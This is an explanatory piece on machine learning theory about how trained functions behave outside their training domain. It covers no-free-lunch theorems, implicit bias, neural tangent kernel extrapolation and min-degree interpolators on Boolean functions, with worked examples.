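# How learned functions behave outside their training domain

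## Why training examples do not settle what a function does elsewhere

Machine learning produces a function from examples instead of having a programmer write it by hand. To build a spam filter, for instance, a programmer collects training examples, which are emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A learning algorithm, or learner, then adjusts a function until its outputs match the marks. The resulting filter is useful only if it also correctly classifies emails that nobody has marked.

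Training examples do not determine what a function does elsewhere, because many functions, often infinitely many, match any given set of examples and can disagree on every other input. The function a learner returns depends on the learner as well as on the data. How learned functions behave outside their training examples is an old question in the philosophy of induction. Machine learning researchers still study it, and can answer it for small cases by proof or by experiment.

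The *seen domain* is the part of the input space from which the training examples come, and the *unseen domain* is everything outside it. The seen domain is usually much larger than the training set. If the filter's 50,000 training emails are all in English, for example, the seen domain is English email in general, and Finnish email is in the unseen domain. An *interpolator* is a function that matches every training example exactly, and its *extension* is what it does on inputs outside the training set. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to return one interpolator rather than another. Some of that bias may be an explicit rule, such as an instruction to keep the function's adjustable numbers small. The rest is the *implicit bias*, which comes from the training procedure and the architecture (how the function is put together from its adjustable numbers).

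*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies how learned logical functions extend to inputs outside the training domain. They write that "all bets are off" on the unseen domain, because training does not reward a learner for doing well there, though its bias will still produce some answer.

### Infinitely many functions fit

Suppose a function f matches all the training examples, and let g be any function that is zero on every training input. Then f + c·g also matches all the examples for every number c, because on a training input x it equals f(x) + c·0 = f(x). On other inputs g can take any value, so the examples do not determine what a matching function does there.

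In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use three training examples that map 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, fits them, but so does x + c·(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At the input 0, this function equals −352c, which can be any number, depending on c. A fourth example at 0 would leave only one possible value of c, but adding multiples of x(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to the remaining function gives a new family that fits all four examples.

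The function g can also be zero on the whole seen domain, which matters more in practice. Abbe and colleagues write yes/no inputs as 1 and −1 and consider training data in which one input, x1, is always 1. The factor (1 − x1) is then zero on every example the learner could see in training, so adding any multiple of it to a function does not change the function's output on those examples.

When there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs, one can count the rules that fit the training examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which a learner predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. There are 8 possible bowls and 2 to the power 8, or 256, possible rules. If the learner has tasted six of the eight bowls, four rules still fit, one for each way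 of labeling the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two bowls, one of the four rules makes both predictions right, two make exactly one right, and one makes both wrong. Averaged over the four rules, any prediction is therefore right half the time.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a general count of the functions that fit a set of observations. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs observed, k to the power (n − m) functions fit, and at any unobserved input, equal numbers of them give each of the k outputs. If the inputs and outputs in their example are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three points.

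### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved one of the results now called "no-free-lunch" theorems. If learners are scored only on inputs outside the training set, and each answer is counted as right or wrong, then every learner has the same expected error when averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. For yes/no questions, that error is one half.

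Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem applies even to procedures that look absurd, such as anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert showed that the two procedures have the same error on inputs outside the training data, when averaged over all possible target functions.

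In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had argued that to predict anything beyond its examples, a learner must favour some rules over others for a reason that the examples do not supply. A learner with no preferences treats every conceivable rule as possible until an example contradicts it. After six bowls of oatmeal, it has four rules left. For each remaining bowl, two of those rules classify it as "tasty" and two as "not tasty", so the learner has no grounds for either prediction and can only repeat what it has seen.

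The standard reply to Wolpert's theorem is that weighting all possible labellings equally is less neutral than it looks. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, following earlier critics, it amounts to assuming that each new label is a fair coin toss, however many examples came before. All learners perform equally well under that assumption because nothing can be learned, but nobody believes that it holds in our universe.

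Wolpert (2020) responds in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denying ever having recommended the equal weights and treating them as a device for comparing algorithms. Wolpert argues that saying the real world is not uniform does not favour any algorithm unless one also says how it is not uniform and why a given algorithm suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since Wolpert introduced the weighting over possible worlds. They seem right about that. But they keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging, which is that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. On their view, a learner can still be justified relative to a model, meaning the set of candidate functions its user chose to supply. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) restates the point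 and adds that no model has an absolute justification.

The two sides agree that every learner has a bias, but disagree about what the theorem implies for trusting learners in general. Someone who wants to predict what a particular trained network will do on a particular kind of input needs to know which bias the network has and whether it suits the task. The average over all possible worlds is of little use for this.

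Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a good track record cannot ultimately justify a bias, because the same counting argument applies to learning problems themselves. If each past problem is treated as an example and the next problem as an unseen input, logic still allows any function to be behind the next problem. Preferring a function because it belongs to a small, simple class meets a similar difficulty, since a rival that fits the same examples can belong to an equally small class. In their whole-number example, with remainders taken on division by 19, f(x) = x is one of 361 straight lines, but the rival function that fits the same three points is one of 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x².

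The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1954 with the invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after that time. "Grue" is more complicated than "green" only in a language that starts from "green" and "blue".

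### One example and three answers

A small case shows how a bias determines which candidate is learned. There is one training example, with input (1, 2) and output 5. The model is linear, with output w1·x1 + w2·x2, where training adjusts the *weights* w1 and w2. Any pair of weights with w1 + 2·w2 = 5 fits the example. In the notation above, f is x1 + 2·x2, g is 2·x1 − x2 (which is zero at the training input), and the interpolators are f + c·g, where c can be any number.

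*Gradient descent*, which in one variant or another trains nearly all neural networks, starts from some initial weights and improves them in small steps. It needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the current output is; here the loss is the squared difference between the output and 5. Each step moves the weights a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For this model the step works out as

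change in (w1, w2) = 2 × step size × (5 − current output) × (1, 2).

The last factor is the training input, so every update is a multiple of it. Both weights start at zero, so they stay on the line of multiples of (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, they go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and the remaining error halves with each update. The only point on that line that fits the example is (1, 2), and training converges to it.

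This is also the *minimum-norm solution*, which means it has the smallest sum of squares among all weights that fit. The sum of squares for f + c·g is 5 + 5c², which is smallest when c is zero. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves the general statement in the same way. When gradient descent starts a linear model from zero, the weights remain a combination of the training inputs. Any other solution adds a component at right angles to those inputs, which increases the sum of squares. This preference for small weights is an example of implicit bias because the loss has no term that rewards them.

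Another learner might follow an explicit rule to minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Since x2 is 2 in the example, a unit of weight on x2 contributes twice as much to the output as a unit on x1, so the fit with the smallest sum puts all the weight on x2, at (0, 2.5). The weights (5, 0), which ignore x2, also fit the example. The three settings give different outputs on the new input (1, 0).

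| Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Gradient descent can also reach the other two rows from different starting points. If it starts at (4, −2), the output on the training input is 4 − 4 = 0, the same as when it starts from zero, so the updates are also the same and again add up to (1, 2). Training ends at (5, 0). If it starts at (−1, 0.5), it ends at (0, 2.5). The loss is identical at every step of all three runs, so an engineer could not tell them apart from the training curves.

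Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, states that gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss converges to the weights closest to the starting weights, out of all those that fit the training data. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) adds that the step size does not affect which weights training reaches, as long as it converges. The starting weights matter because training can change the weights only along the training inputs. Any part of the starting weights orthogonal to those inputs has no effect on the training outputs, so training leaves it unchanged. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) uses this to reach the minimum-norm solution through the choice of starting point alone.

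The way a model is written also affects which solution training finds. Vardi describes a model that is still linear in its inputs, but each weight is the difference of two squares, and training adjusts the numbers being squared. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest sum of absolute weights, here (0, 2.5), when the starting values are very small, and towards the minimum-norm solution when they are very large. In a full neural network, the architecture, starting weights and training rule all contribute to the bias, and the result is much harder to work out.

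The minimum-norm solution's answer of 1 on (1, 0) can still be wrong. If the true rule is "five times x1", it is off by 4. A small norm is also not a reliable sign that a solution extends well in realistic problems. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that the norm did not predict how well linear models did on new data, and describes it as a very small part of the explanation.

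### Why more of the same data cannot decide

Learned functions are usually checked with an *in-distribution test*, which measures how often the function is right on new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. Suppose that in the example above the data source only ever produces inputs whose second number is double the first, such as (1, 2), (3, 6) or (−2, −4), with an output of five times the first number. That line of inputs is the seen domain. All three weight settings are right everywhere on it, so each would get a perfect score on a test with a million new examples, even though their outputs on the input (1, 0) are 1, 0 and 5. If two functions agree throughout the seen domain, they produce the same output on every test item, so any score computed from those outputs is the same for both.

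Such a test detects errors inside the seen domain, and it will expose a learner that has only memorised its examples. In the oatmeal case, suppose the two untasted bowls are the ones that are both hot and bright. Further samples will eventually include them and show which of the four rules is right if the kitchen serves all eight kinds and those two were missed by chance, but not if the kitchen never serves them.

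Real data contain noise, and rival functions may agree only approximately on the training domain. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how reliably such functions can be told apart. If two candidate processes typically differ by ε on the training domain, and there are n measurements with random noise of typical size σ, then any method of choosing between them will correctly identify at least one of the two, when it is the true process, with a probability of at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is one hundredth of σ, this limit is about 52 per cent with 100 measurements and 69 per cent with 10,000. If ε is zero, it is 50 per cent however many measurements there are. The limit also applies to cross-validation and to the loss on held-out examples.

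The reply to Wolpert does not help here, because Aguilar and colleagues do not average over all possible worlds. Their result needs only two smooth, plausible candidates. Data from outside the seen domain does help, even if it comes from just beyond the edge, provided the candidates diverge quickly there. Where they differ by half the size of the noise, a standard statistical test on 36 measurements picks the right one about 93 per cent of the time.

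## A linear rule learned from the standard basis inputs

A linear function of d numbers has d weights, one for each number. The *standard basis inputs*, written e1, e2, ..., ed, each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. When d = 2, e1 is (1, 0) and e2 is (0, 1). A linear function returns its first weight on e1, its second on e2, and so on, so these d outputs give all the weights, which determine the output on every other input. Someone who already knows that a function is linear can therefore check it completely by testing it on these d inputs.

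If the function is not known to be linear, its values on the d standard basis inputs barely constrain its values elsewhere. Suppose the correct answer on every standard basis input is 1. The only linear function that fits is the sum x1 + x2 + ... + xd. But the sum of the absolute values also gives 1 on each of these inputs, and so do the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) and the largest absolute value. On (1, 1) these three functions give 2, 1.41 and 1. For d = 2, they belong to the family (|x1|^p + |x2|^p)^(1/p), where p is at least 1 and the largest absolute value is the limit as p grows. At (1, 1) the formula equals 2^(1/p), which can be any number above 1 and up to 2. The disagreement grows with d. On a list of a hundred ones, the three functions give 100, 10 and 1.

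The sum of the absolute values is hard to rule out by testing because it equals the linear function on every input without negative numbers. If the inputs are prices or counts, an in-distribution test of any size gives both functions the same score. They differ on (−1, 0), where the linear function gives −1 and the sum of the absolute values gives 1.

### From a wide network to a kernel

A linear model trained on the standard basis inputs has only one way to fit them, but a neural network has many. In a two-layer network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This operation, max(0, z), is called the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit). The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Two hidden units can produce x1 as max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1), or |x1| as max(0, x1) + max(0, −x1). The network can therefore represent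 the linear function and the sum of absolute values equally easily, and it can approximate the Euclidean length to any desired accuracy. The function it computes depends on training.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found a case in 2018 where mathematicians can work out the result of training. If a network is extremely wide, starts from random weights on a suitable scale and trains in tiny steps, it can fit its examples without any single weight moving far. The output then changes almost in proportion to the weights:

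output after training ≈ starting output + sum over all weights of (change in the weight × sensitivity of the output to that weight at the start).

This is a linear model like the one in the previous section, with the sensitivities in place of the input numbers. Gradient descent again finds a minimum-norm solution. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), K(x, x′), is the sum of the products of each sensitivity at x and the same sensitivity at x′. It measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the limit of infinite width, K is given by a fixed formula. The trained network's output on x, averaged over random starting weights, is then a sum with one term a·K(x, x′) for each training input x′, where the coefficients a make the sum match every example. Networks under these conditions are in the *NTK regime*.

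### Straight lines along every ray

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to analyse how ReLU networks behave outside their training data. Its Theorem 1 covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. Along any ray t·v from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant as t grows, and the difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The constant depends on the direction v and on the training data.

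A hidden unit is either on (passing its sum through) or off (returning zero), and the output is linear as long as no unit switches. For an input t·v, a unit with weights w and a constant term b computes the sum t·(w·v) + b, and it is on when that sum is positive. When t is large, t·(w·v) determines the sign, unless w is almost at right angles to v. The share of units that will still switch at some larger t falls as 1/t.

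Every ReLU network of finite size eventually becomes linear, since it has finitely many linear pieces. Theorem 1 gives a rate for this, and in experiments the networks became linear almost immediately. Xu and colleagues trained networks on simple nonlinear functions in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they fitted straight lines to the outputs along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data. In more than 96 per cent of cases, the line explained over 99 per cent of the variation.

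A network like this cannot follow a target that keeps curving. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions matched them inside the training range but failed outside it. However, the theorem does not rule out any of the three rivals above, because the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean length and the largest absolute value are all exactly linear along each ray from the origin. The networks extrapolated the sum of absolute values correctly with some settings but not others.

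The theorem also applies only to inputs far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) covers the reverse case, where the training data are very far from the origin and the test input is close to it. It derives a predictor that is quadratic near the origin.

### The prediction from two examples, and from four

For a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms, Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give the kernel as

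K(x, x′) = x·x′·k0(u) + |x||x′|·k1(u),

where u is the cosine of the angle between x and x′, |x| is the Euclidean length of x, and

k0(u) = (π − arccos u)/π,
k1(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

The quantity k0 is the fraction of the hidden units on for x that are also on for x′.

Suppose the target is x1 + x2 and the training inputs are e1 and e2, so the target value is 1 for both. The formula gives K(e1, e1) = 2 and K(e1, e2) = 1/π, or about 0.318. By symmetry, both examples have the same coefficient a, and fitting them requires a·(2 + 1/π) = 1, so a is about 0.431.

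The input (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to each example, and K is 3/2 + 1/π, or about 1.818, for both. The prediction is 0.431 × (1.818 + 1.818), or about 1.57, while the true value is 2. The prediction is worse at (−1, 0). No hidden unit is on for both e1 and −e1, so K(−e1, e1) is zero and only e2 contributes. The prediction is 0.431 × 0.318, or about 0.14, while the true value is −1.

The shortfall grows with the number of inputs. With a hundred standard basis inputs, each with the answer 1, the same calculation gives about 12.6 on the list of a hundred ones. The linear function gives 100 there and the Euclidean length is 10, so the wide network's output is much closer to the length than to the linear function's value.

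Adding −e1 and −e2 to the training data, each with the answer −1, makes the prediction exactly x1 + x2 everywhere. The formulas imply that k0(u) + k0(−u) = 1 and k1(u) − k1(−u) = u, so K(x, e1) − K(x, −e1) = 2·x1 for every input x. Coefficients of 1/2 on e1 and e2 and −1/2 on their negatives therefore fit all four examples and give this prediction.

This is an instance of Lemma 1 in Xu and colleagues. If the training data contain d orthogonal inputs and their negatives, a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime learns any linear target exactly. The wide network needs 2d examples, compared with d for a linear model, because little can be inferred about its response in one direction from its response in the opposite one. Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by computing the kernel predictor for 100 randomly rotated sets of such examples, and found a test error of zero to machine precision.

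However, small changes to the kernel can break the exact result. Many networks have constant terms, which are equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1. When the kernel includes this input, training on the four examples ±e1 and ±e2 gives a prediction of about 6.4 at (10, 0), where the true value is 10. Xu and colleagues note that zero error depends on using one particular implementation of the kernel, since implementations differ in their settings.

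### Training data in every direction

Collecting exactly 2d well-placed examples is impractical, so Theorem 2 in Xu and colleagues replaces them with a condition on the data source. The seen domain must contain a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. If the target is linear, the prediction of a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime then converges to the target at every input as the number of examples grows. The proof shows that a large enough random sample will contain examples very close to a set that satisfies Lemma 1. A shorter explanation applies to networks without constant terms. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so a network that matches the target at one nonzero point on a ray matches it along the whole ray.

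To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks on linear targets with 1, 2 or 32 inputs. Each network had 10,000 training examples, with every input between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10, and was tested on inputs up to 20 or 50 in either direction. Networks whose training data covered all directions extrapolated well over many choices of depth, width and learning rate. The researchers then removed some directions from the training data, either by fixing the first input at 0.1 or by allowing only positive or only negative values for some inputs. Errors outside the training data became much larger, although the targets were still linear.

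Xu and colleagues selected the version of each network with the lowest error on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. This in-distribution test could not detect the problem because its examples had only positive values, so it never tested the network on negative ones. They compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, which also lacks some combinations of features.

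The activation function (the operation that each hidden unit applies to its sum) matters as much as the data. Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with three others and found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target:

- Networks with the S-shaped tanh function extrapolated tanh targets but not the others, and only if the training range was wide enough to show the curve flattening out.
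- Networks that squared each sum extrapolated quadratic targets with two layers but not with four, because further layers produce polynomials of higher degree.
- Cosine networks were hard to train on data with many inputs, so the researchers tested them only on cosine targets with one or two.

The shape of a single unit can mislead about how the whole network behaves, though. In the measurements reported in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though GELU itself, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens towards zero on one side.

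A network that extrapolates only linear functions can still be useful if a designer builds the nonlinear part of the task into its architecture. For example, to find the length of the shortest route to a point on a road map, one can add each neighbouring point's shortest distance to the length of the road from that neighbour, then take the smallest sum. Xu and colleagues trained networks that take this minimum by design, so the networks only had to learn the addition. Trained on graphs with 20 to 40 points, they extrapolated to graphs with 50 to 70 points and to longer roads than any in training. Networks that summed the neighbours' values instead of taking the minimum did much worse. The successful networks could extrapolate because their designers already knew which nonlinear step the task required.

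### What the NTK leaves out

In the NTK regime the sensitivities stay fixed, so a network cannot develop new features of its inputs during training. Bietti and Mairal wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether leading networks work this way. According to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), the equivalence with a fixed kernel does not hold at finite width, and the best networks outperform their kernel counterparts by wide margins. The equivalence can fail even at infinite width. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a scaling that divides the output by the number of hidden units instead of by its square root, so the weights have to change a lot to produce an output of ordinary size.

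The scale of the starting weights alone can change what a network learns from the standard basis inputs. In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) analyse two-layer ReLU networks trained in infinitely small steps on orthonormal inputs such as e1, ..., ed. They prove that as the starting weights shrink towards zero, training approaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the NTK regime, training instead minimises the change from the starting weights. When the starting weights are small, the hidden units first turn towards a few shared directions while still tiny, and then grow. If the target is 1 on both e1 and e2, the shared direction is (1, 1), and the network computes max(0, x1 + x2).

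This function is correct at (1, 1), where the kernel predictor is wrong, but at (−1, 0) it gives 0 instead of −1. The table compares it with the other functions that fit e1 and e2.

| Function | Output on e1 and e2 | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (−1, 0) | Output on (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function x1 + x2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
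| Largest absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU network, NTK regime | 1 | 1.57 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| ReLU network, very small starting weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Boursier and colleagues also trained a network of 60 hidden units on two examples, with target −1 at input −0.5 and target 1 at input 2. The network received each input number along with a constant. It learned a function with two kinks, although a straight line fits both examples and earlier researchers had conjectured that a network would learn a linear function whenever one fits. According to their formula for the limit, the function follows the straight line between the two training inputs and bends at each of them to half the slope outside. At 10 it gives 4.2, compared with 7.4 for the line.

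The proof requires inputs at right angles or very nearly so. With random starting weights, the result is likely to hold only if the number of hidden units grows exponentially with the number of examples. The proof still shows that the description "a two-layer ReLU network trained on e1 and e2" fits more than one function.

### Theorems on stable extrapolation

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Using it once, anywhere in the network, keeps the average prediction bounded at every input, whatever the training data.

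In experiments, small networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. Bounded outputs may be safer for a robot arm that receives an unusually bright camera image. But a network with bounded outputs will fail to match x1 + x2 far enough from the training data, because that target has no bound.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that accurate extrapolation is possible for certain very smooth targets. Usual guarantees bound the error on data from a new source by the error on data from the familiar source plus a penalty for the distance between the two. These bounds are uninformative when the distance is large, since more examples do not reduce the penalty. Adcock and colleagues instead assume that the target is *holomorphic*, meaning that it extends smoothly to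 complex-valued inputs, and that later input variables matter progressively less. The m training inputs are random points with every variable between −1 and 1. Under these assumptions, the worst error in a larger box, with every variable between −ω and ω, tends to zero as m grows.

How large the box can be depends on how smooth the target is. Let B be the sum, over all variables, of numbers that are smaller the smoother the target is in each variable, and let ε be the overall allowance in the definition of the target class. With ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1), the condition is

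(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1)·B < ε,

for some p between 0 and 1, and the error then falls roughly as m^(1 − 1/p). For p = 1/2, the error falls roughly as 1/m. Reaching ω = 1.25 then requires 7B < ε, and reaching ω = 2 requires about 51B < ε, so the larger box demands a target about seven times smoother by this measure.

The theorem covers polynomials and tanh networks, but the networks come from a family that the proof constructs to imitate polynomials. Any network in this family that minimises the training loss extrapolates well, so the useful bias comes from the choice of family, and the theorem does not depend on gradient descent. Adcock and colleagues also trained an ordinary fully connected network on a standard formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range fell steadily with more data, though more slowly than its error inside that range.

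These results qualify a stronger claim by Rocha and colleagues that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process behind the data. They argue that ReLU networks can learn linear targets because both are piecewise linear. That match is not sufficient, since a wide ReLU network can represent x1 + x2 perfectly and still predicts 0.14 at (−1, 0), where the correct value is −1, after training on e1 and e2. An exact match is also unnecessary if a small error is acceptable, because Adcock and colleagues prove that approximations can be arbitrarily accurate in a limited region beyond the data. However, their training inputs fill a box around the origin and so include negative values of every variable, while the standard basis inputs include no negative values.

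## A logical rule with part of its truth table withheld

A rule with d yes/no inputs has a truth table of 2^d rows. Suppose the training data contain every row except those where two particular inputs are both "no". This gap is far smaller than the one around the standard basis inputs, but a network can still give wrong answers on the missing rows. Abbe and colleagues use *generalization on the unseen* to mean performance on such rows after a learner has fitted all the others perfectly. This setting has no sampling error, so the outputs on the missing rows depend only on the learner's bias.

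### Logical rules as sums of products

If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, the product x0·x1 is 1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ. This rule, also known as XOR, is called the *parity* of the two inputs because its value depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd.

Every function of such inputs equals exactly one sum of products of distinct variables, each with its own coefficient. Squares never appear, because x² is 1 for both possible values of x. The coefficient of a product is the average, over all 2^d inputs, of the function's value times that product. For example, the majority vote of three voters is

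(x0 + x1 + x2 − x0·x1·x2)/2.

If all three vote 1, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and if one switches to −1, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The *degree* of a function is the number of variables in its longest product, so the majority vote has degree 3.

The *degree profile*, a finer measure, lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. For the majority vote it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). The smaller of two profiles is the one with the smaller entry at the first position where they differ. The *min-degree interpolator* is the interpolator with the smallest profile. It is unique because the average of two different interpolators with the same profile would also fit the data and would have a smaller profile.

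If x0 is always 1 in training and the target is x0·x1 + x0·x2·x3, the min-degree interpolator is x1 + x2·x3. The function x0·x1 + x2·x3 also fits the training data and has degree 2, but its degree profile is larger because it has two degree-2 terms instead of one.

### One missing row

Suppose the target is x0·x1 and the training set omits the row where both inputs are −1. Every remaining row has at least one input equal to 1, so (1 − x0)(1 − x1) = 0 on these rows. Expanding this gives x0·x1 = x0 + x1 − 1, and the right-hand side is the min-degree interpolator.

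| Input (x0, x1) | In the training data | x0·x1 | x0 + x1 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | yes | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | yes | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | no | 1 | −3 |

A learner that returns the min-degree interpolator gets a perfect score on any in-distribution test. On the missing row, the interpolator outputs −3 instead of 1, so even the sign is wrong.

Every interpolator that uses only these two variables has the form (1 − α)(x0 + x1 − 1) + α·x0·x1. Abbe and colleagues call α the *leakage*, the share of the high-degree solution in the learned function. On the missing row the output is −3 + 4α, so the sign is right only if α is above 3/4.

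In the majority example, voters 0 and 1 never both vote −1 in training. The same substitution turns x0·x1·x2 into x0·x2 + x1·x2 − x2, and the min-degree interpolator is

(x0 + x1 + 2·x2 − x0·x2 − x1·x2)/2.

When voters 0 and 1 both vote −1, the learned function equals 2·x2 − 1, which is 1 if the third voter votes 1 and −3 otherwise. The majority is −1 in both cases, so the learned function has the right sign on half of the missing rows. Unlike the true rule, the min-degree interpolator does not treat the three voters alike, so a bias towards low degree can work against symmetry.

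### Why long products cost more

Abbe and colleagues prove that a *random features model* learns the min-degree interpolator. This model is a two-layer network whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. It approximates a wide network in the NTK regime. Their Theorem 11 applies when the target depends on a fixed number of the d inputs and the activation function is suitable. With enough hidden units, gradient descent from zero output weights then reaches the min-degree interpolator, plus an error that vanishes as d grows.

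The proof depends on the size of each product's coefficient in a random hidden unit. Each of the unit's input weights has a typical size of 1/√d. A product of k variables can arise only through k of these weights multiplied together, so its squared coefficient is typically about 1/d^k. To give such a product a sizeable coefficient in the final output, the output weights need a sum of squares of order d^k. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squares, so it avoids long products where shorter ones can fit the data.

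For the parity example, a rough calculation shows how the preference depends on d. If a product of k variables costs exactly d^k times its squared coefficient, the total cost is

d²·α² + (2d + 1)·(1 − α)²,

which is smallest at α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)². The leakage is then 0.56 for d = 2, 0.12 for d = 15 and 0.05 for d = 40. The other inputs are irrelevant to the rule, but adding more of them pushes the answer on the missing row from −0.78 towards −3. In experiments, Abbe and colleagues also found less leakage in the random features model with 40 inputs than with 15.

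The activation function can remove this preference for products of fewer variables. If each unit squares its sum, single variables and products of two are equally strong in it, so training doesn't favor the shorter ones. With ReLU the preference is inconsistent, because products of three, five or any larger odd number of variables are unusually weak. Abbe and colleagues trained random features models on x0·x1·x2 + x0·x3·x4·x5 with x0 always 1. The model with ReLU replaced the first product with x1·x2, but split the second evenly between x3·x4·x5 and x0·x3·x4·x5. The model with the activation function (1 + z)^6 dropped x0 from both.

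### Networks that train all their layers

Abbe and colleagues use linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, to study training in which all the weights change. The target is linear, and one input is always 1 in training. That input and the network's constant term therefore have the same effect on the network's output during training, and the researchers ask how training divides the total between them.

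A single-layer linear model that starts from zero divides the total equally between the constant term and the frozen input's weight, since both receive the same updates. In a network with more layers and very small starting weights, the last layer's constant term affects the output directly, so it grows at full speed from the start. The update to any other weight is proportional to the weights that connect it to the output, which are still tiny. By the time they have grown, the constant term already accounts for nearly the whole total, and the frozen input ends up with almost no weight.

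Abbe and colleagues prove this for networks of any depth in which each input has its own chain of weights, and for two-layer fully connected networks whose starting weights meet a certain condition. For deeper fully connected networks it is a conjecture, which an experiment with a four-layer network supports. If the frozen input's true coefficient is c, the trained network is off by about 2c whenever that input is −1.

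The evidence for *Transformers*, the architecture behind today's language models, is experimental. A Transformer combines information from different input positions through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. Abbe and colleagues trained 12-layer Transformers on three 15-input targets, using every row of the seen domain, and averaged the results over 10 runs. For all three targets, the learned function was very close to the min-degree interpolator.

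One target was x0·x1 with the row (−1, −1) missing. Another was x0·x1 − 1.25·x1·x2 + 1.5·x2·x0, with training data only from the half of the inputs where x0·x1·x2 = 1. On that half, x0·x1 equals x2, x1·x2 equals x0, and x2·x0 equals x1, so the min-degree interpolator is x2 − 1.25·x0 + 1.5·x1. On the other half, the target is the negative of this function.

The third target was the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring variables arranged in a circle, and training left out every input with x0 = x1 = x2 = −1. The target stays the same when the variables rotate around the circle, but the min-degree interpolator does not. The interpolator is off by 8 on each missing input, and an eighth of all inputs are missing, so its mean squared error over the full truth table is 8. The Transformer's error was 8.14. Abbe and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the output when the variables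 change places, and the error fell to 0.95. To choose this penalty, they had to know that the target was symmetric.

Not every network had such a strong bias:

- A fully connected network with four hidden layers showed noticeable leakage, which increased with the learning rate (the step size of the updates). For x0·x1 it stayed below 0.5, too low to give the missing row the right sign.
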